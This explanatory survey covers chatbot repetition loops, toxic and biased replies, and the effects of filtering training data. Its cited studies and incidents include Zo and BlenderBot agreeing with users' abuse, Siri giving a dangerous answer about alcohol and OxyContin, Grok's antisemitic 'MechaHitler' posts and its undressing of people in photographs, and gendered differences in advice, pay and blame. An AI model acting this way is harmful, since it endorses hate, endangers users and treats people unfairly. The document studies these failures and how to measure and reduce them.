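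Li and colleagues also used it against contradictions. A speaker who has said that they like watching baseball but don't like running would contradict themselves by saying "I love running". Yet the ordinary model gave this reply a higher probability than "I despise running", perhaps because it shares more words with the earlier statement. The researchers trained the model on pairs of statements that people had labelled, and treated every token of a contradictory reply as unwanted.

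Given a full dialogue and two prepared replies, one contradictory and one consistent but unrelated, the ordinary model assigned the higher probability to the consistent reply about 37% of the time. After training, it did so 70% of the time. Because the replies were prepared, the test doesn't measure how often the model would contradict itself in conversation.

Unlikelihood training comes closest to addressing the cause of repetition because it changes the probabilities that make loops likely. But both studies predate today's reasoning models, which can loop because they can't find the next useful step, and making the repeated sentence less probable would not provide that step.

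### Catching a loop early

Duan and colleagues tried to predict loops from a reasoning model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the text inside it. A simple classifier gives each sentence i a score xᵢ for how much its hidden states resemble those in a loop. The program then keeps a running total:

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

The value r is the average score in normal reasoning, so a single high score soon fades from the total, while a series of them builds up. The program raises an alarm if the total stays above a threshold for several sentences.

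Across eight models, the method caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before they began, typically at least 1,300 tokens ahead, but raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal replies. The test used roughly equal numbers of looping and normal replies, but loops are much rarer in real use. If 10 replies in 1,000 would loop, a detector that caught 76% of them and had a 28% false alarm rate would raise about 8 correct alarms and 277 false ones. Stopping a reply at every alarm would do more harm than good, though a second check that takes little compute might be worthwhile. The method does not cover loops of digits, since a long calculation may legitimately repeat them.

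LoopGuard, by Xu and colleagues, acts after repetition has begun. It monitors how varied the recent tokens are, how well the text compresses and how long the model's predictions have been nearly certain for every token. If some of these signals persist and the end of the text is repetitive or has stopped adding anything new, LoopGuard deletes the repeated part from the model's stored calculations. It keeps the opening instructions, a sparse sample of older text and a little recent text. If the loop returns soon afterwards, it keeps even less of the recent text.

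On prompts designed to cause loops, LoopGuard reduced the share of looping outputs by more than 90 percentage points. Unlike a repetition penalty, it interrupts the feedback that sustains a loop, but it doesn't correct whatever started the loop. It also deletes stored text, which could remove a detail the model needs later.

### Removing overused phrases

None of these methods prevents a chatbot from giving thousands of people the same metaphor, because each reply contains it only once. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a list of phrases that a model overuses. When the model writes one, the program goes back and makes the model continue differently.

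This method removed every listed phrase without lowering the researchers' measures of quality, but lists of 1,000 to 8,000 phrases cut the model's text generation speed by 69% to 96%. At those speeds, a reply that normally takes 10 seconds would take between about 32 seconds and 4 minutes.

The researchers therefore also trained the model itself to avoid repetition. Their software finds a model's overused phrases, creates training examples and adjusts the model. The adjustment is designed to make those phrases less probable without changing anything else. By their measures, this worked better than DPO, a common form of preference training. They tested it on creative writing and recommended that human raters check the results.

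This kind of training changes how likely the model is to use a phrase, but only for the phrases on the list. If a model no longer writes "time is a river", it may give everyone its next most likely metaphor instead.

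## Why do models give toxic replies, and how often?

Developers have long used lists of banned phrases to block insults, but these lists can't catch every harmful reply because some of the worst ones contain no offensive words.

### Three routes to a harmful reply

*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways a conversational model can do harm. The most obvious is to start the abuse, as Tay did when it posted that it hated feminists and that they should burn in hell. What counts as offensive can depend on who is listening. A chatbot called Alana once read out a news article saying that Santa Claus was "definitely dead", which is harmless unless a young child hears it.

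A model can also agree with a user's abuse. When researchers told Microsoft's chatbot Zo that women exaggerate their problems at work, it replied "Heck women:(". Dinan and colleagues named this the ELIZA effect, after the 1966 chatbot that repeated users' words back to them.

The third way models give toxic replies is by answering sensitive questions they are unfit to answer. In a 2018 study led by Timothy Bickmore, a participant told Siri that they were taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, and asked how many drinks they could have that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that it was safe to drink until then, although combining alcohol with OxyContin can be fatal. The reply was not toxic in the usual sense, and a toxicity classifier would have passed it.

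According to Dinan and colleagues, the training data are only part of the cause. Learning from abusive text explains why a model might start the abuse, but a model also has to recognise the situation it is in to avoid endorsing a racist remark or giving dangerous advice. In 2018, Amanda Cercas Curry and Verena Rieser found that a simple model trained on filtered data was less offensive but still responded badly to abusive messages, sometimes flirtatiously. Developers also tended to judge chatbots by how human or engaging they seemed, and a chatbot that agrees with everyone may do well on both counts. Estimates of the share of users' messages that are abusive range from 5% to 30%, so such a chatbot would have many opportunities to agree with abuse.

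### Replies that look harmless on their own

Agreement with abuse is hard to detect because an ordinary reply can become harmful when it follows a racist remark. A classifier therefore has to evaluate the reply together with the user's message.

*On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced DiaSafety, a dataset of about 11,500 such cases, each pairing a message with a reply. Most come from Reddit. The researchers first removed replies that were offensive by themselves, then labelled the remaining pairs as safe or unsafe. They trained one set of classifiers on the replies alone and another on the full pairs. The table gives F1 scores, which are high only if a classifier finds most of the unsafe replies and wrongly flags few safe ones.

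| Kind of unsafe reply | Reply alone | Reply and user's message |
|---|---|---|
| Insulting the user | 63.0% | 85.2% |
| Ignoring a risk to the user's health | 59.2% | 77.2% |
| Giving medical advice | 90.9% | 94.5% |
| Agreeing with toxicity | 80.9% | 94.5% |
| Expressing a biased opinion | 48.6% | 66.0% |
| Overall, including safe replies | 70.6% | 84.0% |

Including the user's message helped least in detecting medical advice, which is easy to spot from the reply's vocabulary. The scores for medical advice and for agreement with toxicity may be too high, because the researchers labelled those cases mostly by program, so one classifier was partly trained to reproduce another's labels. People also found some cases hard to judge, and their agreement on whether a reply ignored a health risk was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

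Ordinary toxicity detectors did very badly on this dataset. Sun and colleagues tested Google's Perspective API and the open-source program Detoxify. Both missed nearly all the unsafe cases when given only the reply, as expected, since the dataset excludes openly offensive replies. They caught many more when also given the user's message, but they flagged more safe replies too. A detector that reacts to toxic words anywhere in the exchange will flag both a polite objection to a racist remark and a polite endorsement of it.

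Sun and colleagues then used their classifiers to test three chatbot models of the time. BlenderBot was the safest overall, but not when users said something toxic, because it tended to agree with them. The researchers suspect this came from training it to show empathy. Larger models were no safer than smaller ones.

### Toxic replies to harmless messages

Chatbots can give abusive replies even to users who aren't abusive. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happened with two public chatbots, a small version of BlenderBot and a larger model fine-tuned on Twitter conversations. They sent the chatbots short posts from Reddit and from the politics board of 4chan, a forum notorious for its toxicity. They counted a message or reply as toxic if Perspective API gave it a score of at least 0.5 out of 1.

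The table's third column gives the study's own figures as shares of all exchanges. The last two columns, calculated from the study's counts, show how likely each kind of message was to get a toxic reply.

| Source of the messages | Chatbot | Toxic reply to a non-toxic message, out of all exchanges | Non-toxic messages that got a toxic reply | Toxic messages that got a toxic reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
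| 4chan, politics | BlenderBot | 5.21% | 7.3% | 11.3% |
| 4chan, politics | Twitter model | 2.68% | 3.7% | 15.3% |
| Reddit, politics | BlenderBot | 0.97% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| Reddit, politics | Twitter model | 1.46% | 1.7% | 13.1% |
| Reddit, films | BlenderBot | 0.45% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Reddit, films | Twitter model | 0.84% | 1.0% | 8.1% |

Toxic messages were always more likely than non-toxic ones to get a toxic reply, but they were much less common, so a large share of the toxic replies were to non-toxic messages. This share was 62% for BlenderBot on 4chan posts, and between 38% and 48% for each chatbot across the four Reddit forums in the study.

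A post rated non-toxic can still be harmful. 4chan's politics board has many calmly worded conspiracy theories about ethnic groups, which could easily score below 0.5. Si and colleagues found that many of the non-toxic 4chan posts that drew toxic replies from BlenderBot were questions, or concerned race, gender or politics. The Reddit figures are a better guide to what an ordinary user might have seen, but even on Reddit, posts about politics drew toxic replies about twice as often as posts about films.

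Both chatbots are long out of date. The BlenderBot version had only about 90 million parameters, and neither model had the preference training that later assistants receive.

### Toxicity in shared conversations

In *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give the broadest count for more recent products. They collected 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025 that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had made public through the products' sharing features. They found the links in the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages.

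The Detoxify classifier flagged at least one of the model's replies in 3.0% of conversations, and OpenAI's moderation tool did so in 5.8%.

| Product | Conversations | Toxic reply, Detoxify | Toxic reply, OpenAI | Toxic user message, Detoxify | Toxic user message, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 102,740 | 3.1% | 6.0% | 10.7% | 7.5% |
| Perplexity | 17,305 | 0.7% | 2.2% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
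| Grok | 14,415 | 5.2% | 8.1% | 11.0% | 7.1% |
| Gemini | 7,402 | 2.9% | 6.3% | 10.1% | 7.9% |
| Claude | 946 | 4.8% | 5.2% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| All | 142,808 | 3.0% | 5.8% | 9.7% | 6.8% |

Grok had the highest rate and Perplexity the lowest by both measures. Perplexity is mainly a search tool, and its conversations averaged 1.4 exchanges, compared with 5.3 for ChatGPT. Each conversation therefore had fewer chances to include a toxic reply, but Perplexity's rate per reply was also the lowest.

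Claude had the second-highest toxicity rate according to Detoxify but the second-lowest according to OpenAI's tool. With only 946 conversations, a measured rate of about 5% could plausibly reflect a true rate anywhere between 3.5% and 6.5%. Detoxify also flagged a larger share of Claude's individual replies (6.4%) than of its conversations (4.8%), which is possible only if the flagged replies were concentrated in conversations that were longer than average.

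These rates don't measure how often chatbots insulted people. A classifier may flag a villain's threats in a story or a swear word the user asked the model to translate. The average Detoxify scores suggest that such replies affect the rates: the models' replies scored lower than users' messages for insults, threats and identity attacks, but slightly higher for obscenity. Yan and colleagues also used a low threshold, counting a message as toxic at a Detoxify score of 0.1. Si and colleagues had used 0.5 with a different classifier, so the two studies' rates are not comparable.

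Other choices make the rates too low. The classifiers scored individual messages, so they would miss most of the polite agreement that DiaSafety contains. About 27% of the material was in languages that Detoxify could not handle.

In all five products, conversations with more toxic user messages also tended to have more toxic replies. The correlation was between 0.45 and 0.66, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the conversations in the same order. The models may have been matching the user's tone. The subject of the conversation could also explain the correlation, since a user who asks for help with a violent scene and a model that writes one will both use violent words.

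The biggest uncertainty is that people chose which conversations to share. They might keep an embarrassing exchange private, or post a chatbot's reply because it was shocking. Yan and colleagues think users mostly shared conversations they considered appropriate or valuable. Comparison with earlier collections supports this. OpenAI's tool flagged 3.2% of replies in the shared conversations, compared with 5.2% in WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers keep their chats. WildChat has its own bias, because its users knew researchers were collecting their conversations. It also covers different models, so selective sharing may not explain the whole gap.

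### Grok in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on the social network X when users tag it. On 8 July 2025 it posted that people with surnames like Steinberg "keep popping up in extreme leftist activism". When a user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with the problem, it recommended Adolf Hitler. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that Grok also called itself "MechaHitler". xAI suspended Grok's replies that evening.

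According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI traced Grok's posts to an update on the night of 7 July that accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours.

The evidence is strongest for the role of these instructions. xAI experimented with them to find which lines caused the behaviour, and Willison (2025) reproduces the company's account. xAI blamed a line describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another instructing it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third instructing it to reply like a human and be engaging. Over the previous weekend, xAI had also added a published instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Czopek noted that the antisemitic posts followed that change, but xAI did not blame that instruction.

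Two months earlier, on 14 May, someone at xAI had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, which caused it to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball and taxes. The company promised to publish its instructions from then on, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*.

Posts on X contributed by giving Grok hateful context to respond to. Its remarks about surnames were a response to a troll account, using the name Cindy Steinberg, that had called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists". xAI said that the instruction to match the tone of a post made Grok follow earlier posts in the thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused. Dinan and colleagues named this kind of agreement after ELIZA, though in Grok's case the instructions encouraged it. Musk similarly said that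 Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

The role of training is less clear. In the apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". But none of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and the user who asked about a historical figure had not named one, so the model must have learned those associations somewhere. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that xAI had trained Grok partly on posts from X.

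Musk also seemed to blame the training. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the instructions, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. Outsiders can't check this because xAI has disclosed little about Grok's training data, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* notes. The old instructions explain the timing of the posts, but not why a request to be blunt and engaging led Grok to praise Hitler.

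The episode also affected Grok's next version, Grok 4. It has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and repeated it. Willison quotes xAI as saying it changed the instructions again to prevent this.

### Grok since then

From August to October 2025, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, held more than 25,000 chats with six models to test how they handled antisemitic and extremist content. JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem* reports that all six had gaps. Grok did worst at detecting and countering such content, according to OECD's *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026). xAI had removed the old instructions before the chats took place, so those instructions can't explain Grok's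 result.

IBTimes UK (2026) reported that in August 2026, users got Grok to post abusive claims about Musk by asking it to repeat text from their profiles. Like Tay, Grok was partly repeating what its users had written.

The most serious complaints since then concern images. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could use Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that this produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The European Commission is investigating.

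Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026 over sexualized images made with AI. Virginia's lawsuit alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*). Grok's developer, now a subsidiary of SpaceX, says it acted promptly to tighten protections when people misused the tool.

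### Weaker answers in Persian

A model may reject a slur in one language but accept it in another. In March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, the ADL asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 the same questions in English and Persian. All four were worse at identifying and rejecting antisemitism in Persian (ADL, 2026).

When asked whether recent American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike", Gemini always pointed out in English that the term was antisemitic. Its Persian replies rarely did, and mostly discussed national interests and strategy. Asked whether Donald Trump was a "puppet for the Jews", Grok replied in English that there was no credible evidence for this. One of its Persian replies said that he was not a puppet "in the strictest sense", which leaves open the possibility that he is one in a looser sense. Replies like these contain no abuse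 themselves, so a toxicity classifier given only the replies, without the questions, would probably not flag them.

ADL's *Lost in Translation* suggests that the training text explains much of the difference. The Persian word for "Jewlike" is a common derogatory adjective, so it probably often appears in training text without comment. English has far more news coverage and scholarship that identifies antisemitic ideas and explains what is wrong with them. Native speakers who rate replies during training may also overlook a word they hear every day.

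The Persian replies were also shorter, and some treated the war as a hypothetical future event. ChatGPT's English replies contained nearly 300 links, while its Persian ones had none. Some of the failure to challenge antisemitic claims may therefore be part of a general drop in quality.

The study compares the content of the replies but gives no failure rates. The researchers wrote questions that someone who had come across conspiracy theories might ask, which makes them harder than ordinary questions. They translated the Persian replies with another version of Gemini, and a native speaker checked only 20 of them. Asking four models eight questions ten times in each of two languages would produce 640 replies, but ADL reports 800.

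## Do models treat women and men differently?

A single reply seldom reveals gender bias, so researchers compare large numbers of them.

### Bias in a fantasy game

In *Queens are Powerful too*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2019) studied LIGHT, a medieval text adventure game. Crowdworkers wrote descriptions of its characters, and others then played those characters in conversation. The game had 258 male characters and 159 female ones, and the descriptions mentioned men nearly three times as often as women. Several of the women were wives or mothers who spent their days cleaning. Reviewers checking for offensive content flagged none of those descriptions.

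The researchers took a model pretrained on Reddit comments, fine-tuned it on the game's dialogues and compared its replies with what people had written at the same points. By a rough calculation from their figures, male words such as "king" made up about 73% of the gendered words in the human replies and about 88% of those in the model's. Even where people had used only female words, 78% of the model's gendered words were male. One of its replies was "my name is abigail. i am the king of this kingdom."

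Decoding may explain part of this. The model used beam search, which can turn a slight preference for "king" over "queen" into a strong one.

Dinan and colleagues tried three remedies. The first added a copy of every dialogue with the gendered words swapped, so that "grandmother" became "grandfather". The second added 507 dialogues, about 6% of the original number, based on a more balanced set of characters. When the researchers asked crowdworkers for diverse new characters and gave a female adventurer as an example, the workers still invented about three times as many men as women, and the researchers discarded the male characters.

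The third remedy labelled each training example by whether the reply contained male words, female words, both or neither. The trained model then follows whichever label it receives.

| Training | Male share of gendered words where people used only female ones | Male share where people used both | Word overlap with the human reply (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human replies | 0% | 50.7% | |
| No remedy | 78.0% | 80.1% | 11.4 |
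| Swapped words | 56.2% | 58.0% | 11.6 |
| New dialogues | 72.1% | 86.5% | 10.4 |
| Control label | 2.7% | 45.9% | 11.4 |
| All three | 7.1% | 50.9% | 12.0 |

The test overstates how well the control label works, because the model received the label that matched the human reply and didn't have to work out which words belonged there. A chatbot in use has no human reply to take the label from, so its developer would have to choose one. When the researchers set the combined model to avoid gendered words, evaluators found it harder to guess the speaker's gender and found the conversations just as engaging.

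Swapping words helped even without the hint, but it also made the model use fewer male and female words. The new dialogues alone had little effect. A safety classifier rated 10.4% of replies offensive for the model that combined the remedies, compared with 14.3% for the model without them and 13.0% for people.

Counting gendered words misses many stereotypes. If a queen says she spends her days on embroidery, the count of female words goes up even though the line is a stereotype. The researchers' word lists also left out "wench" and "hag", both common in the game.

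### Bias about people and bias towards users

*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes bias in how a model describes or evaluates people from bias in how it treats its user. For example, a model might underrate Emma when a recruiter asks it to assess her résumé. It might also give her more timid advice than it would give James when she asks how to negotiate her salary. A model could rate Emma and James equally and still advise them differently, so models need to be tested for both kinds of bias.

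A counterfactual test can detect either kind. Chatbots usually sample their replies, so a single pair of replies that suggests nursing to Emma and engineering to James could be due to chance. Researchers have to compare how often each name gets each suggestion.

### OpenAI's test on real prompts

ChatGPT can remember a user's name, and in 2024 it had access to the name in about 15% of chats. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested whether the name biases how the chatbot responds to the user. They took 1.1 million opening messages from real ChatGPT conversations and had OpenAI's models answer them as if the user had a typically female or male name. They left out later messages because those depend on the chatbot's earlier replies. The opening messages came from 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter, and from a random sample of all chats.

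GPT-4o judged the pairs of replies. When it knew which reply had gone to a woman, it called almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and it often did so again after the researchers swapped the labels. They therefore hid this information and asked which reply, if either, a stereotype would assign to a woman. Their measure subtracts the pairs that reverse the stereotype:

$$H = \Pr[\text{pair fits the stereotype}] - \Pr[\text{pair reverses it}]$$

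For example, one prompt asked for five projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose women get education projects 60% of the time and men get engineering projects 60% of the time. A random pair of responses, one to a woman and one to a man, then fits the stereotype in 36% of cases (0.6 × 0.6) and reverses it in 16% (0.4 × 0.4), so H, the difference, is 20%. If both groups got each answer half the time, H would be zero, even though a quarter of the pairs would fit the stereotype. When the researchers asked for "some" projects instead of "5", the difference between the names disappeared.

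Crowdworkers rated 50 pairs to check GPT-4o's ratings as the judge. Their average ratings on gender had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's, but agreement on race was weaker. Models from Anthropic and Meta matched the human gender ratings about as well as GPT-4o did, so OpenAI's use of its own model as judge probably made little difference.

On the random sample of chats, the rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. Open-ended tasks had higher rates. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% when writing stories, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. Qualities such as accuracy and clarity did not differ significantly by gender.

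Rates were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from a user-written profile. This may be because the profile came with an instruction that it was irrelevant to 99% of requests.

Eloundou and colleagues also tested four models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage that includes preference training. On a selection of tasks, stereotype rates were roughly 3 to 12 times lower afterwards, although other changes at that stage may have contributed. Before this training, GPT-4o mini answered "What is 44:4" with a remark about adults and infants for a user named Melissa and one about chromosomes for a user named Anthony. After it, the model told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

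The study used only English prompts. It also could not detect bias triggered by how people write, because it paired both names with the same message.

### Questions designed to expose bias

Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, used a program to write realistic questions, try them on smaller models and build on the ones that drew the most biased answers. They checked the questions by hand, then put 145 questions about sex, along with others about race and religion, to nine leading models.

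In one question, the model has to write an email proposing how three founders should divide their company's shares. Grok 4 suggested giving a male founder 40% and the final say on key decisions, but a female founder an equal third and a role centred on team building and collaboration.

More than 65% of the questions about sex drew a biased answer from at least one of the nine models. If the models' errors were independent, each would need to give a biased answer to only about 11% of the questions to produce that figure. On a scale from 1 (no bias) to 5 (strong bias), average scores for sex ranged from 1.41 for GPT-5 to 1.95 for Qwen3-235B. When the questions implied sex, race or religion through a name instead of stating it, the overall measure of bias fell by about 40%.

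### Hiring and pay

Hiring tests measure how models treat the people they evaluate. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave models 120 real résumés under different names or pronouns. The models were 14.46% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they generally rated women as more qualified, but most offered women less money. The largest gap was in consulting, where one model offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Across all industries, the gap was under 3 cents. Telling the models to be fair or to explain their reasoning did not reliably remove the differences.

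That research began as a 2024 thesis and tested models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) covers 13 models, some of them much newer. Ten favoured women by 0.18 to 5.8 percentage points. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men, and GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no significant gap.

### Blame for the same conduct

In *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to users who admit to behaving badly. Their benchmark, GAMA-Bench, has 1,298 scenarios, each with one version that begins "I am a man" and another that begins "I am a woman". In one scenario, the user asks whether it was reasonable to spend money meant for feeding a couple's bees on something else. They used a second model to measure how often the replies put all the blame on the user.

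| Model | Conflict with a partner: man / woman | Public conflict: man / woman |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% / 67.9% | 78.2% / 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9% / 66.6% | 61.4% / 51.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 76.7% / 39.3% | 70.9% / 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.2% / 61.0% | 71.4% / 66.1% |
| Kimi-2.5 | 95.7% / 88.2% | 84.3% / 82.5% |

Across all ten models tested, men received full blame more often than women, by about 23 percentage points in conflicts with a partner and 6 points in public conflicts. Women received more sympathy and more explanations for their behaviour. Using a different judge almost never changed the direction of these differences.

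The larger gap is harder to interpret because the partner's gender changes along with the user's. In these scenarios men have wronged a girlfriend and women a boyfriend, so the models may be harsher on men, more protective of women, or both. In the public conflicts only the user's gender changes, so the 6-point gap is better evidence of bias against men.

Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, found a similar pattern with single sentences. They wrote 27 versions of each of 550 statements, such as one that a person deserves a raise for working hard, and asked nine models whether each version was fair. The models tended to judge statements about men less favourably and those about non-binary people more favourably.

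### Why the results conflict

Some of these findings are compatible because the tests measure different things. A model can favour women in hiring and blame them less, but still offer them lower pay or stereotyped advice.

According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), an earlier benchmark based on real résumés found GPT-3.5 biased against men in every industry it covered, whereas the 13-model audit found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men. The wording of the task and gendered language in job advertisements may affect which sex a model favours.

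Forcing a choice can also magnify a small preference. In *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), openly available models read 332,044 Indian job advertisements and chose between two equally qualified candidates, a woman and a man. Mistral's Ministral chose the woman 1.4% of the time, and Google's Gemma chose her 87.3% of the time. If a model scores one candidate 5.1 and the other 5.0, sampling at temperature 1 picks the first about 52% of the time, but greedy decoding always picks the first. Asking separately whether to hire each candidate might reveal almost no gap.

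When a model chooses between two names, their order can matter more than their gender. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) tested five small models that run on local computers by asking which of two names best fitted a sentence, such as one about someone filling out their taxes. The models preferred female names overall, but their preference for whichever name came first was much stronger. The researchers estimated that the odds of choosing the first name were 2.5 to 22 times the odds of choosing the second. Putting a male name second multiplied the odds of choosing the first name by a further 1.3 to 2.2. The researchers call the task contrived, and a preference between two names in a made-up sentence doesn't show that a user would be harmed.

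Researchers also signal gender to models in different ways, such as through a name or an explicit statement. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that measured differences between groups can change in size and direction depending on the cue. Explicit statements produce stronger bias than subtler cues, according to *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026). This may help explain why the effects were much larger in GAMA-Bench, where users state their gender, than in OpenAI's test, which used names.

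The two studies also found different effects of training. Reinforcement learning reduced stereotypes in OpenAI's models, but Si and colleagues found that later training of small Qwen models often made replies to men more punitive relative to those to women. Training a model to avoid stereotypes about women doesn't necessarily teach it to treat men and women alike. Gerszberg and colleagues similarly suggest that models may overcompensate when they detect a risk of bias.

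### When a different answer is right

Models are sometimes wrong to treat women and men the same. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) give the example of the United States military draft, which applies only to men. They tested ten models on 16,000 questions, including ones where the correct answer depends on the group, and found that existing methods for reducing bias can make models worse at recognising such differences.

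*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) argues that models may recognise the differences but default to treating everyone the same because it is simpler. Results improved across ten models when the model was asked first to identify any relevant difference and then to decide.

A conversational model often has to guess the user's gender. Women generally need more iron than men until menopause, so a user who says she is a 30-year-old woman and asks how much iron she needs should get the figure for women. If the model knows only that the user is called Emma, it could give both figures. Eloundou and colleagues note that nobody can reliably infer gender from a name, but that some personalisation might make replies more useful on average.

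Staab and colleagues handled this by lowering a question's score when the user's sex was relevant to the answer. Someone still has to decide when it is relevant. Abeliuk and colleagues point out that current methods for reducing bias can't distinguish an unfair difference from a sensible adaptation.

### Low rates in a mass product

Suppose a chatbot answers a billion messages a day and knows the user's name in 15% of them. If H were 0.05%, within the range OpenAI reported, changing the name would produce a stereotyped difference, beyond what chance explains, in the replies to about 75,000 messages a day. Few of those users would notice, because each sees only one reply.

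The average also doesn't show where the bias occurs, because it includes requests to fix code or correct grammar, which leave little room for stereotypes. A company that used GPT-3.5 Turbo only to write stories would have had a stereotype rate more than 20 times the upper limit for random chats.

In hiring, even a small gap can affect many people if companies use the same model. The smallest significant gap in the 13-model audit was 0.18 percentage points. At that gap, 100,000 résumés with men's names would receive 180 fewer positive decisions than the same résumés with women's names. At the largest gap, 5.8 points, they would receive 5,800 fewer.

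## Does filtering the training data help?

Conversational models learn some of their toxicity and bias from their training text, and filtering that text makes a pretrained model less toxic. But filters also remove a lot of harmless text, much of it about women and minorities, and a model trained on very little abusive text can be harder to make safe later.

### How a filter works

A filter scores each document. The simplest kind looks for words on a blocklist, while others use a classifier that estimates how likely the text is to be toxic. The developer then sets a threshold and deletes, rewrites or adds a warning label to any document that scores above it.

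In dialogue data, the filter can score single messages or whole conversations. If one person posts a slur and another objects, a filter that scores messages separately might remove the slur and leave the objection without its context. A filter that scores the whole conversation might remove both.

The threshold determines which mistakes the filter makes. Suppose a dataset has a million documents, 10,000 of them toxic. A hypothetical classifier might give these results:

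| Threshold | Toxic documents missed | Harmless documents removed | Toxic share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,000 | 4,950 | 0.40% |
| 0.2 | 1,500 | 49,500 | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 500 | 198,000 | 0.06% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 catches another 1,000 toxic documents but removes another 148,500 harmless ones.

Outsiders seldom know which threshold a company chose. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and Grok-2 did not mention filtering out harmful text, and the one on Google's Gemma covered it in a short paragraph.

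### Lower toxicity at a price

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained one model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages, and three more on filtered versions of it. To filter the data, they scored the documents with Perspective API, which estimates the probability that a text is toxic. Each model then wrote 25 short continuations of each prompt, and the researchers counted the prompts for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5.

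| Filter threshold | Documents kept | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 4% | 17% | 41% |

Human raters also found the filtered models less toxic. But C4 was already fairly clean, partly because its creators had used a blocklist. Only 0.6% of its documents had a toxicity score of 0.5 or more, meaning they were more likely to be toxic than not. Such documents made up less than 1% of those that the strictest filter removed.

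Losing so much text made the model worse. After the strictest filtering, it predicted text about as well as an ordinary model a third of its size. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, its accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

The toxicity scores also became less reliable. After the strongest measures, Perspective still rated some continuations as likely toxic, but human raters judged most of these harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5. Lowering the scores further might therefore remove harmless text about gay people without making the model less abusive.

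### Whose text the filters remove

Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors equally well. Filtering made its predictions worse for both groups, but more so for women. Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern for ethnic minorities compared with European Americans, and for tweets in African-American English compared with tweets in white-aligned English. African-American English was already rare, at 0.07% of the documents in C4.

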